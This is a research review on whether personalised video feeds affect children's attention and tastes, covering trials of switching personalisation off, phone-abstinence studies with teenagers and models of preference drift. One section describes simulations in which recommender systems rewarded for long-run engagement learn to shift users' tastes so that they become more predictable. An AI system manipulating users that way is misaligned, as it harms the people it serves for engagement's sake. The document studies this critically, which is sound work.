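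*Genome-wide analysis of screen behaviors among adolescents identifies novel loci* (Frei, Filiz and colleagues, 2025) studied 16,027 Norwegian adolescents, with an average age of about 14. It found a genetic correlation of 0.42 between ADHD and time spent communicating with friends on social media. This correlation could arise because the same genes affect both traits separately, or because genes affect one trait, which then affects the other. The researchers tested for a causal effect between the traits and found no sign of one, but their test was probably too weak to detect it.

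The Norwegian results also support Nivins and colleagues in one way. ADHD had a genetic correlation of 0.39 with gaming and 0.33 with watching television, not much lower than with social media. If shared genes were the main reason why social media predicted rising inattention in the American children, gaming and television should have predicted it too, but they didn't. Genes probably explain a good part of the link between total screen time and attention, but they are a less convincing explanation for a link that appears only with social media.

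Other factors could still explain that pattern. Karolinska Institutet reports that the children's average social media use rose from about 30 minutes a day at age 9 to 2.5 hours at 13. Over the same years, many of them would have got their first phone, gone through puberty, started going to bed later and had less supervision from their parents. Children who reached these stages early probably also started using social media early. An eleven-year-old with a phone in the bedroom may sleep badly because of TikTok, messages from friends, or having nobody come in to turn off the light, and researchers cannot tell which by asking about hours of social media use.

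## What happens when personalisation is switched off or use is cut?

Adults generally use an app less when researchers switch off its personalisation. It is much less clear whether their attention improves, because only one small trial has reported test scores, and it found no change. No trial of this kind appears to have set out to study children. The trials with teenagers have restricted whole apps, so they can't show whether recommendation was the problem.

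### Why this is the most direct test

Taking TikTok away from children removes every feature of the app and cuts some children off from their friends. Switching off personalisation leaves the rest of the app in place, including the short clips and the swipe to the next one. If children are randomly assigned to either this version or the usual feed, personalisation is the most likely cause of any difference between the two groups.

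Switching off personalisation may still affect people indirectly. For example, they might find the new feed dull, watch less, and sleep better as a result. The better sleep would be a real effect of the change, even if the choice of clips had done nothing to their brains.

Something also has to replace the personalised feed, and the replacement varies between trials. TikTok users in the European Union can turn personalisation off because EU law requires the option, and Tubefilter reported in 2023 that they would then see popular videos. Trials have also used random posts, the feed that Douyin gives to people who are logged out, or posts from accounts the user follows. Popular videos are probably more fun than random ones, so a trial that uses them will tend to find a smaller effect from switching personalisation off.

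Personalisation has to be switched off during an experiment, because a recommendation system that keeps running will adapt to the experiment. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform's campaign to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted clips of celebrities telling viewers to rest, but only to a randomly chosen group. In the week of the campaign, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the reminders stopped.

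Luo and colleagues think that some viewers simply liked the celebrities. The system had rarely shown these viewers celebrity videos, so it had little evidence of their interest until the campaign provided some. It then recommended more celebrity videos. A trial of bedtime reminders for children could go wrong in the same way if it left their feeds running.

### How much less people use the app

The largest test took place in India. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with TipTop (a pseudonym), a TikTok-like platform with about 200 million users. From February to December 2023, the platform showed random posts to 2 million randomly chosen users and kept the usual ranking for another 6 million. Users had agreed to such tests in the terms of service but did not know they were in one, so they had no reason to change their behaviour to please the researcher.

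Kalra analysed 231,814 active users of the app in Hindi. Those who got random posts spent 35% less time on it over a month, a drop of about two and a half hours from just under seven, but saw only 14% fewer posts. If both figures describe the same people, they spent about a quarter less time on each post (0.65 ÷ 0.86 = 0.76). If rapid switching between clips disrupts concentration, a random feed might be worse for them, minute for minute, than the personalised one, because they flick through it faster.

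In a follow-up survey, the users whose behaviour changed most said they were spending more time on other platforms, so not all of the saved time went to sleep or books. A teenager whose TikTok feed was dull would probably also spend more time on Instagram if that feed was still interesting.

On average, users with the random feed saw 27% fewer "toxic" posts, meaning those that software rated as abusive or hateful. But people who had seen very few of these posts before saw about 13 a month with the random feed, compared with 10 for similar people who kept the personalised one. Personalisation had been showing more of this material to people who engaged with it and less to everyone else. A child who skips nasty videos could therefore see more of them with a random feed.

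The 35% figure may not apply to children on TikTok. It comes from users who spent less than 15 minutes a day on the app studied, and much of what they looked at was greetings and religious posts. TikTok's popular videos are also likely to hold people's attention better than posts picked at random.

*For you vs. for everyone* (Dekker, Baumgartner and Sumter, 2025), one of two trials that used TikTok itself, followed 88 users for a week with their normal feed and then for a week with a less personalised one. In the second week, participants opened TikTok less often and spent less time on it. They also reported more control over their use and less enjoyment. The trial measured use from screenshots, which are more accurate than people's guesses.

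However, everyone had the two weeks in the same order, and no group kept the normal feed throughout. Filling in a daily survey about TikTok could make someone cut down by the second week, whatever the feed was like. The drop in enjoyment is harder to explain that way, and it fits the obvious explanation that people watched less because the videos suited them less.

*What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) reports a two-week experiment with 612 users in the European Union, comparing those who turned personalisation off with others who used TikTok as normal. Problematic use fell among those who turned it off, but their mental health and hostility towards people with opposing politics did not measurably change.

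Problematic use was measured by questionnaire, and the participants knew which group they were in. Those who had just spent two weeks on a duller TikTok for a study about its effects may have been inclined to report feeling more in control. The summary of a conference talk at SIPS (2025) listed 700 participants while the experiment was still running. If the difference between 700 and 612 reflects people dropping out, and they were the ones who most missed their old feed, the result would overstate the benefit.

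In a third trial, in 2022, a team including economists at Peking University randomly assigned people in China to use Douyin as usual, only while logged out, or not at all for four weeks. The design put about 75 people in each group (Gao, 2022, *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage*). *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* reports that the logged-out group used Douyin less than the comparison group after the four weeks ended. They also thought worse of it and rated themselves as more efficient at work or study. Those who had stopped using Douyin showed no significant change in use afterwards, and their mental health was worse.

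The lasting drop may have occurred because a month of worse videos weakened the habit or the app's appeal. The recommendations could also have been out of date when these people logged back in, after a month without data on them. That seems less likely, because the people who quit had supplied no data either and showed no clear drop. But the groups were so small that the difference between them could be chance.

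Logging out is a less exact test of personalisation than switching it off in the settings. Besides changing which videos people see, logging out presumably cuts them off from the accounts they follow and from commenting, and the app may still adapt to what a guest watches.

### Does attention improve?

The Douyin trial is the only one of these to report mental test scores. The researchers combined scores from pattern puzzles and tests of working memory and attention into one index of cognitive ability, which did not change in either group.

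That is weak evidence that personalisation is harmless, because the trial was small. A rule of thumb gives the smallest difference that a trial has a good chance (80%) of detecting:

smallest detectable d ≈ 2.8 × √(2 ÷ number of people in each group)

With 75 people in each group, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect is 0.46, close to what researchers call a medium effect. The gaps between heavy and light users of social media in the big American study were mostly 0.1 to 0.3. Adjusting for people's starting scores would help somewhat, but the trial could easily have missed an effect of the size that surveys suggest. Averaging attention scores with pattern-puzzle scores also dilutes any change in attention alone.

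A larger version has since run. In *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, Gao, Gao and colleagues planned to use the same three groups for four weeks from December 2024, then follow people for another four. The plan includes the Stroop test of colour naming and a question about whether people could focus on what they were doing. *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)* (Gao, 2025) gives a target of 250 people per group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.25. The team has not posted results on the trial registry.

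One finding on patience is more positive. Economists use "time preference" to mean how willing someone is to wait for a larger reward. In a typical question, which also appears in the plan for the second Douyin trial, people can take 10,000 yuan today or leave some of it for a year to earn a 10% bonus. The more they leave, the more patient they are.

*The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference* (Gong, Li and Zhang, 2025) reports two experiments with Chinese university students. In the first, about 300 students browsed short-video apps for a set time, half of them with recommendations turned off, and then answered questions about money. The second involved about 200 students and lasted four weeks. Students with recommendations off were more patient. The effect appeared only in men, which Gong and colleagues attribute to men's preference for more stimulating videos.

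In the first experiment, unlike most of the others, everyone watched for the same length of time, so the students with personalised feeds can't have become impatient by watching for longer. If the result is sound, what they watched must have made the difference. This is the best sign so far that personalised selection can affect thinking apart from its effect on how long people watch.

There are reasons to be cautious about this finding. The researchers finished collecting data in May 2023 and registered the study two years later, when they could already see the results. A difference between men and women can also turn up by chance when researchers divide a sample in several ways. Patience about money is related to impulse control, but it is quite different from being able to finish a page of maths.

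People may also need time to get used to a different feed. *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) studied 200 Chinese undergraduates, half of whom avoided personalised feeds for 14 days and used subscriptions, searches and lists of followed accounts instead. This group rated how far their choices of content felt like their own on a five-point scale. Their average fell from 3.65 to 3.28 after one week, then rose to 3.92 after two, so a one-week trial would have suggested that the change made people feel less free. Their anxiety about choosing what to watch also rose at first, peaking on day three, and then fell.

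The students also reported seeing a wider range of subjects. The score for this rose from 2.14 to 2.48, or from about 8 or 9 of the 24 listed categories to about 12. A week after they returned to their normal feeds, it had fallen to 2.22, or about 9 categories.

Students in this experiment also had to turn off YouTube's autoplay, and the feeds they moved to had more posts from people they knew. Zhu and Wang accept that they did not isolate the effect of recommendation. They also left out 32 people who withdrew or broke the rules. If most of these people were in the group with the harder task, those who remained in that group would be unusually self-disciplined.

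A newer trial tries to separate the choice of videos from the time spent on them. *The impact of algorithm and digital addiction on human capital accumulation* (2025) is the registration for an experiment with about 900 Chinese undergraduates, planned for the four weeks before their final exams in late 2025. It has four groups:

| | No time limit | Time limit on apps |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations on | Normal use | Limit only |
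| Recommendations off | Switch-off only | Both |

If recommendations harm students only by keeping them on their phones, turning recommendations off should help less when a time limit is already in place. If the choice of videos also matters, students with both changes should do better than students with the limit alone. The planned outcomes include attention in class, sleep and final grades, which are closer to what parents care about than a colour-naming test. The registration has no results yet.

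### The participants were not children

The ages in these experiments matter a good deal for this subject. The table includes the two trials without results.

| Experiment | Who took part | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Kalra | Users of an Indian app, with all ages averaged together | Nearly 11 months; main results cover one month |
| Dekker and colleagues | 88 TikTok users; no ages in the abstract | 1 week |
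| Masciantonio and Gugushvili | 612 TikTok users in the EU; no ages in the abstract | 2 weeks |
| First Douyin trial | General population and university students | 4 weeks |
| Second Douyin trial | Adults over 18 | 4 weeks |
| Gong and colleagues | University students | One session, or 4 weeks |
| Zhu and Wang | Undergraduates aged 18 to 27, average 20 | 2 weeks |
| Four-group trial | Undergraduates in their first three years | 4 weeks |

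The Indian experiment may have included some teenagers, since the platform drew the millions of participants from its ordinary users. But its averages are not specific to teenagers, and Kalra studied hateful content rather than attention. No randomised test of personalisation appears to have reported results for children.

### Cutting teenagers' use

Trials with under-18s have limited or removed social media instead of switching off personalisation. They can show whether less use helps, which many families want to know, but not which feature is responsible for any effect.

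*A Pilot Randomised Trial on Smartphone and Social Media Abstinence* involved 82 pupils aged 13 to 18 at British schools. For 21 days, 26 gave up smartphones and social media, 26 did the same but had a basic "brick" phone, and 30 carried on as usual. The researchers used questionnaires, wearable devices and cognitive tests. One or both of the groups that gave up smartphones slept longer and were less sleepy by day than the pupils who carried on as usual. Low mood, stress and working memory also improved.

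Working memory is part of executive function, so this is the nearest thing to experimental evidence that phones affect teenagers' thinking. The researchers call it tentative. By the same rule of thumb, comparing 26 pupils with 30 will reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.75 or more. When researchers test many outcomes in two small groups, a few improvements can easily appear by chance. Pupils who knew they were in the phone-free group may also have tried harder or felt more hopeful.

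The gains had disappeared two months later. If pupils had returned to their phones by then, this would fit an effect that depends on recent use, such as tiredness from late-night scrolling. A pupil who sleeps an extra half-hour may remember more digits the next day, then lose the advantage as soon as the late nights return. The gains could also have been due to chance.

The British government tried milder restrictions in May 2026. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes what 13-to-17-year-olds in England and their parents said before and after a month under one of three rules or with no change.

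| Rule | What families reported | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes a day for each app | More deliberate use, some help with revision | Too short for a conversation; the rule that families broke most |
| No social media from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. | The most consistent improvement in sleep | Teenagers moved their use to earlier or later hours |
| Apps removed | The strongest improvement in focus | Loss of contact with friends, and a hard first week |

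Teenagers often said they concentrated better in lessons, and some thought this was because they slept more. Their accounts are useful for learning which rules families find workable. They are poor evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers considered families' preferences when assigning them to groups, and some families then followed a different rule from the one they were given. A family that chooses to delete TikTok probably expects that to help. The month also included a school holiday with good weather, when many teenagers would have slept longer and gone outside more anyway.

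None of the rules covered YouTube. A boy who deleted TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat could still spend the evening on YouTube Shorts, which also has a personalised feed, endless scrolling and clips of the same length. Many of these teenagers used Snapchat mainly to talk to friends, so if his concentration improved, fewer messages would be as plausible an explanation as fewer recommended videos.

Researchers have planned a much stronger trial, called IRL ("in real life"), in Bradford, a city in the north of England. Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, leads it with Dan Lewer of Born in Bradford, a long-running study of local families. University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* reports that about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, from ten secondary schools, will take part. For six weeks, a phone app will limit some pupils to a total of one hour of social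 media a day and block it between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m. The other pupils will install the same app, but it will only record their use.

The researchers will randomly assign whole year groups rather than individual pupils. A girl who loses Snapchat in the evening while her friends keep it may become miserable because she is left out, and her misery would look like an effect of using less social media. She would miss out on less if her whole year had the same limit.

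Assigning whole year groups makes the trial less precise, because pupils in the same year tend to resemble each other. Suppose the year group accounts for 2% of the differences in anxiety between pupils, and the 4,000 pupils are in 33 year groups of about 121. The trial would then be as precise as one that assigned about 1,180 pupils individually (4,000 ÷ (1 + 120 × 0.02)). It could still detect a difference of about 0.16, far smaller than the abstinence pilot could detect.

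Even so, the trial's registration, *The IRL Trial* (2026), lists anxiety as the main outcome, followed by depression and wellbeing, and includes no test of attention. The researchers will also ask about sleep, which could help test the displacement theory. Unlike the government's pilots, the trial limits YouTube, though an app on a phone can't stop a pupil watching it on the family television. The feeds remain personalised during the permitted hour, so a good result would support time limits but wouldn't show that recommendation had caused the harm.

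There are no results yet. According to Born in Bradford's *The IRL trial*, the full trial is due to start in autumn 2026, after a smaller test of the methods. Schools can join until the end of March 2027, and the team hopes to finish its analysis by mid-summer 2027. Orben said at the announcement that no high-quality study had yet substantially cut social media use among healthy under-18s and systematically examined the consequences.

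### Why a few weeks can't stand in for a childhood

Four weeks without a personalised feed is plenty of time to see an improvement if the feed distracts someone only for the evening, but an effect that builds up over years is much harder to detect in that time.

Suppose that using a personalised feed from age 8 to 16 steadily lowers a child's attention by a total of 0.2 standard deviations, and that stopping prevents further harm but does not reverse existing harm. Eight years is 416 weeks, so a four-week break would make a difference of 0.2 × 4 ÷ 416, or about 0.002 standard deviations. To detect that reliably, a trial would need more than four million people in each group. A trial with 75 people, or even 4,000, would find no effect even though the harm was real.

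Taking personalised feeds away from adults is also different from never giving them to children. A student who read few books at ten because of YouTube won't make up the missing vocabulary in a month of less engaging videos. And most of the adults in these trials grew up without the feeds that children have now. Someone aged 20 in 2025 was about 15 when YouTube Shorts appeared, whereas a child of eight may have watched short videos since before starting school.

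The effects could be larger on children than on adults, because children's self-control is still developing and they have fewer settled habits to fall back on. The effects could also be smaller in some respects, because a parent can take a six-year-old's tablet away at bedtime, while a student living alone has nobody to do this.

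## Can recommendation change what children come to like?

Personalised feeds are good at learning what people like, and as a result they often show a narrower range of things. It is much less certain that they change what children like. The best evidence that a feed can change people comes from adults on X, and concerns their politics rather than their taste in toys, music or hobbies.

Complaints about feeds tend to confuse these effects. Suppose a ten-year-old starts asking for make-up and her parents blame TikTok. She may have already liked make-up, and the app only detected it. The app may have replaced horse videos she would still enjoy with make-up videos. Or she may like make-up now because she has seen so much of it.

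| What has happened | What has changed | What she would pick from a mixed selection of clips |
|---|---|---|
| The feed has learned her taste | The system's predictions | The same as before |
| The feed has narrowed | The clips on her screen | The same as before |
| Her taste has changed | What she likes | Something different |

A different choice would not be proof either, because ten-year-olds' tastes change anyway. To show that recommendation caused the change, researchers would have to compare her with similar children who had a different feed.

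Even with a large experiment, it can be hard to tell whether recommendations changed what people like or revealed what they already liked. Luo and colleagues think the bedtime-reminder campaign revealed some users' existing liking for celebrity videos. But a week of celebrity videos could also have made some people like celebrities more, and their use afterwards would look much the same.

People also discover their own tastes through exposure. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a work of economic theory, argues that what they learn depends on how varied their experiences are. For example, a child who has only seen science explained by men who shout can't tell whether she dislikes the subject or the way it is presented.

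### How a feed narrows around a fixed taste

Take an invented child who watches 55% of the animal clips in a feed and 45% of the building clips, and skips the rest. The feed starts with an even mix. After each round, the system multiplies each type's share by the child's watch rate, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%:

new animal share = (animal share × 0.55) ÷ (animal share × 0.55 + building share × 0.45)

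The first round gives 0.275 ÷ (0.275 + 0.225), or 55% animals. Each round multiplies the ratio of animal clips to building clips by 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.22. After ten rounds the ratio is about 7.4 to 1, so animals make up 88% of the feed. The child's preference for animals, too slight for most parents to notice, has not changed.

Now suppose that exposure also affects liking. After each round, the child's watch rate for animal clips rises by one percentage point, and the rate for building clips falls by one, for every ten percentage points by which the share of animal clips in that round exceeded 50%.

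| | Animal share, fixed taste | Animal share, changing taste | Watch rate for animals, changing taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| After 5 rounds | 73% | 77% | 60% |
| After 10 rounds | 88% | 99% | 79% |

For the first five rounds the two feeds look much alike, so a record of what a child saw can't show whether the child's taste has changed. When someone resets the feed to an even mix, the child with the fixed taste goes back to watching 55% of animal clips and 45% of building clips, while the other child watches 79% and 21%.

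The company also gains more when the child's taste shifts. Narrowing the recommendations raises the share of clips watched from 50% to 54% if the taste stays fixed, and to 79% if it shifts as well.

There is decent support for the idea that exposure raises liking, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. *Ex2Vec* (2023), which builds the effect into a recommendation method, cites a review of more than forty years of controlled experiments. The paper also describes an older theory in which liking rises with familiarity and then falls, as with a song played too often on the radio. The example above leaves out boredom, so it probably exaggerates how far a child's taste would move.

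Recommendation can also widen what each person explores while concentrating demand across the whole population on fewer items, according to *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026). For example, each child in a class could see more subjects than before, even as the class's viewing became concentrated on the same few things.

### What happens in theory when tastes move too

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, studied this loop mathematically. Their system gives each item a score, s, for how well it matches the user's profile, and turns that score into p, the predicted chance that the user will respond well. The user's true chance is slightly different:

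true chance = p + γ × a × r(s)

The drift, r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²), is positive for items that suit the user and negative for those that don't. It approaches zero at extreme scores, because people with firm opinions are unlikely to move much further. The factor a is the room left for change, which is 1 − p when the score is positive and p when it is negative. The last term, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 for how impressionable the user is.

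A clip with a score of 0.5 has a predicted chance of 62%, but if γ is 0.2, the true chance is 69%. For a clip with a score of −0.5, the prediction is 38% and the true chance is 31%. When the user likes the first clip more than predicted, the system raises its estimate, but the user's liking then rises above the new estimate.

Kalimeris and colleagues proved that this process never settles if the catalogue is varied enough. It could stop only if the user had no preferences, and even the slightest preference pushes the user away from that point. In simulations, some starting from real ratings of films and songs, users became nearly certain to like some items and reject others. This happened faster for more impressionable users. Making a type of content rare gave little protection. Even when it made up 0.1% of the catalogue, an interested user became steadily more likely to see it, as similar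 but milder items led the user towards it.

The proof assumes that people drift towards what they see, so it can't be evidence that they do. The team also ran a three-week test on Facebook with two groups of 37,000 users who had all been getting a lot of videos with borderline nudity. For one group, the system cut the scores of those videos to a tenth. That group saw fewer of them and interacted with content up to 2% more overall. The team did not measure whether these users liked such videos any less afterwards.

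The system in that model favours whatever it expects the user to like now. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examines systems that engineers reward for engagement over a longer period. Such a system can earn more reward by making its users more predictable.

An invented example shows why. A child with broad interests finishes 60 of every 100 clips. A child devoted to one video game finishes 90, because suitable clips are easier to predict. Suppose that showing the first child 20 clips about the game would turn them into the second, although they would finish only 40% of those clips. A system rewarded only for the next clip would not choose them. Over 100 clips, though, the child would finish 80 instead of 60: 8 of the first 20 and 72 of the remaining 80. A system trained by trial and error to maximise the total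 could learn this strategy without anyone at the company intending it.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who chose more consistently when they had certain tastes. They then scored what the users watched by three standards, with higher scores being better.

| System | By users' current tastes (engagement) | By their original tastes | By the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations |
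|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the next response | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Rewarded for long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system produced the most engagement, but what users ended up watching had almost no value when judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted system also shifted tastes, though less. Adding a penalty prevented most of the damage but reduced engagement somewhat.

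The researchers chose a setting where the incentive would show, and their simulated users changed according to an economic theory in which people adopt more convenient tastes. Real children's tastes may not change that way. The incentive is plausible, since Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta on systems trained in this general way. But no published experiment appears to have tested whether such a system makes real people's tastes more predictable.

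Accurate prediction might also stop a taste from forming. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, describes a model by the economist Samsun Knight in which people need some exposure to a style before they enjoy it, but too much bores them. When a simulated user ignores something unfamiliar, an accurate but short-sighted system stops offering it before the user can acquire the taste. Simulated users were better off in the long run with a system that made some mistakes.

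Knight's example is hip-hop, which put off many rock listeners at first. The model is not based on human data, but the argument seems particularly relevant to children, who have had less time to acquire tastes.

### Drift on TikTok

A program sets a sock puppet's preferences, so any change in its recommendations must come from the service. Researchers can therefore use sock puppets to study whether recommendations narrow, but not whether children's tastes change.

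*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used 68 accounts with user ages of 18 to 24 and American internet connections. In one part, 32 accounts each started by watching 25 videos on one of four disputed subjects. For the next 15 days, they watched, liked and bookmarked every cooking video in their feeds and every video that matched their subject and their side of the argument. They skipped everything else.

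| Starting subject (eight accounts each) | Videos on that subject in their feeds |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat-earth theories | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

The accounts all followed the same rules, yet politics filled the feeds of one group while climate change almost vanished from another's. Cooking came to dominate the feeds of the climate and vaccine groups. When other accounts started with both cooking and a disputed subject, cooking became the dominant subject nearly every time. Pecher and colleagues argue that popularity alone can't explain this, because vaccine and political hashtags were both widely used. Whatever the cause, a real feed evidently depends on more than a watch rate for each subject.

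The accounts that began with videos from one side of American politics mostly kept getting videos from that side, with no drift to the left or right. Four accounts that watched both sides got mostly left-leaning videos, and slightly more of them over time, although news events may explain that.

At most, about 80% of a feed matched the account's interests. That isn't a reliable estimate for a child's feed, because the accounts were new, belonged to adults and engaged unusually heavily with their subjects. But a child's interest in animals is probably more like an interest in cooking than an interest in vaccines, and the audit suggests that TikTok readily narrows feeds around popular, harmless subjects.

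Users can get a recommender to show them less of a topic. Kaplan and colleagues made copies of TikTok accounts that had been watching cooking videos, so that they could compare different behaviour from accounts with the same history. Cooking made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for copies that kept watching it, 16% for copies that skipped it, and 4.75% for copies that pressed "Not interested" after each cooking video. The last figure was not measurably different from that of an account with no interest in cooking.

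The button is easy to miss because users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video to find it. A child who has outgrown something and just swipes past it could keep seeing it for some time.

The team then repeated the test with fitness and sports betting as well, for 15 runs in all. The button worked better than skipping in 10 of the 15. When accounts went back to watching their old subject, it returned to the feed in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after using the button. Kaplan and colleagues call this a "relapse", but the accounts were instructed to start watching again. The result measures how readily TikTok brings back an old interest, and a real child might have found a new one in the meantime.

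### Watching something and wanting more of it

These systems treat watching largely as a sign of liking. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested how well that works for adults on Twitter, before it became X. The researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users: the first ten the ranking algorithm would show and the ten latest from accounts the person followed. They then asked each person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

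People wanted to see the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose only slightly more than the latest tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted to see the political tweets it chose less than the latest political tweets (by 0.18 standard deviations). Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest political tweets. People evidently responded to angry political tweets more than they wanted to see them.

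When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, the feed contained less anger but also fewer tweets from the other political side, so asking people what they want could produce a narrower feed. Twitter's own algorithm had raised the other side's share of political tweets from 11% to 16%. The re-ranking used only about 20 tweets per person, though, and a platform has far more to choose from.

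The same gap could easily exist in children. A seven-year-old may watch a frightening clip to the end and not want another, but the system will record a finished video. However, tweets about politics are very different from what a seven-year-old watches, so the size of the gap could be quite different too.

Behaviour can also be a misleading guide to taste because people try to influence what the algorithm shows them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an experiment in which people changed how they responded to songs to shape later recommendations. Almost half of the participants said they did this in ordinary life. A child who skips a favourite song so that it won't come up in front of a friend gives the system inaccurate evidence of what they like.

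### Evidence that a feed changes people

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran the most convincing experiment, published in *Nature* as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American adults to use either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, randomly assigned, for about seven weeks.

About 1,200 of these people had been using the chronological feed before. Those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events, compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Neither their party loyalty nor their hostility to the other party measurably changed.

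Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people already using it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. A child who has subscribed to a dozen toy channels will likewise keep getting toy videos when personalisation is off. So an experiment that only switches personalisation off can miss an effect the feed has already had.

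The experiment can't show that personal selection caused the shift. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news outlets, so a feed with the same political slant for everyone might have shifted views as much. The people who had chosen the chronological feed were also an unusual minority, at 24% of the sample. The result may not apply to children's taste in videos, which is not much like an adult's view of a war.

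*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on a site built to look like YouTube. Nearly 9,000 people received either balanced or politically slanted video recommendations, and the slant had no detectable short-term effect on their opinions. The seven-week study on X may have found a different result because it gave people much longer to change, or because the two services differ.

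Some smaller studies measure something closer to taste. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), a system told volunteers whether they would like the next piece of music. How much these predictions affected their ratings depended on how far they trusted the system, and a prediction of dislike lowered ratings more when trust was higher. However, volunteers rated the music moments after hearing it, and the effect could easily wear off. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a six-week study in which nudges led Spotify users to explore more new music. The increase faded, but some change remained in their listening profiles. This is modest evidence that recommendation can have a lasting effect on taste, in this case by broadening it.

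Outside researchers rarely have the data to work out how earlier recommendations affected a person's later preferences. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023), in which people rated a series of comics, explains that public datasets usually lack the full sequence of what one person saw and how they responded.

### What children understand

Children who understand why a video has appeared may find it easier to ignore or correct the feed. *Understanding algorithmic recommendations* (Ernst, 2025) reports on 26 group discussions with Swiss primary-school pupils about what YouTube recommends. An earlier account of the study, in EERA's conference programme *Focussing Media Literacies and Competencies*, describes 120 pupils aged 11 to 13 from urban, suburban and rural schools in the canton of Zurich. The moderators showed the pupils real screenshots and avoided the word "algorithm",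 so that they had to come up with their own explanations.

The pupils gave good explanations for their recommendations. They attributed them to their own viewing, to what their parents or siblings had watched, or to vaguer actors such as "YouTube". Mentioning siblings was perceptive, because other people's viewing on a shared device can affect recommendations. In the audit in Kyrgyzstan, an adult's earlier viewing on the same device affected what a simulated child was recommended.

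The children enjoyed recommendations that matched their interests and disliked those that didn't. They worried about unsuitable videos reaching children, and discussed regulation and better personalisation as solutions. Some also connected their own time and attention with how platforms make money. Ernst sees this as the beginning of a critical attitude.

One weakness of group discussions is that a single well-informed child can supply the explanation for everyone. Knowing how a feed works also may not change how a child uses it, and the study did not test whether it did. Children would find a change in their own taste especially hard to notice. In the invented example, the child whose taste changes goes from watching half of the clips to watching 79% of them, and would probably think the recommendations had got better.

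### Toys, food, gender roles and identity

Recommended videos often contain material that could plausibly shape what a child wants, including the lavish piles of toys and the gender stereotypes on YouTube thumbnails. There is also some evidence that services match commercial videos to children's interests. Pecher and colleagues report that in their earlier TikTok audit, promotions, both labelled and unlabelled, matched minors' interests five to eight times more strongly than formal advertising matched adults' interests.

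A recommender may show a girl who likes dolls many promotions for them. This could make her want a particular brand without changing her broader taste. Similarly, if a boy who likes crisps asks for a brand after watching a video about it, the video has influenced him, but only a comparison with an unpersonalised feed would show whether recommendation added to that influence.

Narrowing could affect children's ideas about gender roles even if their tastes don't change. Suppose a girl watches 55% of the make-up clips she is shown and 45% of the football clips, and her twin brother does the reverse. After ten rounds of the rule above, her feed is 88% make-up and his is 12%. Their tastes are similar but their feeds are nearly opposite, and each could reasonably conclude that this is what girls or boys are like. This prediction comes from a toy model, but researchers could check it by comparing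 the feeds of real brothers and sisters.

Identity is harder to study than taste because it also involves how a child thinks about her tastes. A teenager who watches running videos might start to think of herself as a runner. The opinion column *Your teenager is still figuring out who they are* (Rapoza, 2026) argues that software designed for engagement should not shape the possibilities open to young people at that age. The worry is reasonable and fits Knight's model, in which people never come to like what they hardly see, but it is still an argument about what could happen. A teenager's sense of who she is would change a good deal between 12 and 16 even without a phone.

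### Parents, friends and television

A common reply is that other people have always influenced children's tastes. Parents choose bedtime books, friends influence which trainers children want, and television advertisers spent decades persuading children to want particular toys. Feeds could be just the latest such influence.

This is right in one important way, because children's tastes are never free of outside influence, even without a feed. Carroll and colleagues ran into the same problem when they needed a standard for harmless change. They used the tastes that users would develop with random recommendations, and admitted that this was only an approximation. Even if a child's feed were random, other people, such as an older brother, would still influence what the child likes.

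But the reply does not show that feeds are harmless. If anything, it makes an effect more likely, because if an hour of television a day can affect what children want, an hour of YouTube probably can too. Feeds also influence children differently from television, friends and parents. A television channel shows every child the same cartoon, so children see some things they wouldn't have chosen and can talk about them at school the next day. Friends get bored of slime and suggest something else. Parents may be clumsy, but they usually care what becomes of the child. A feed adjusts to each child's responses, often to increase engagement, and parents may never see it if it's on a phone.

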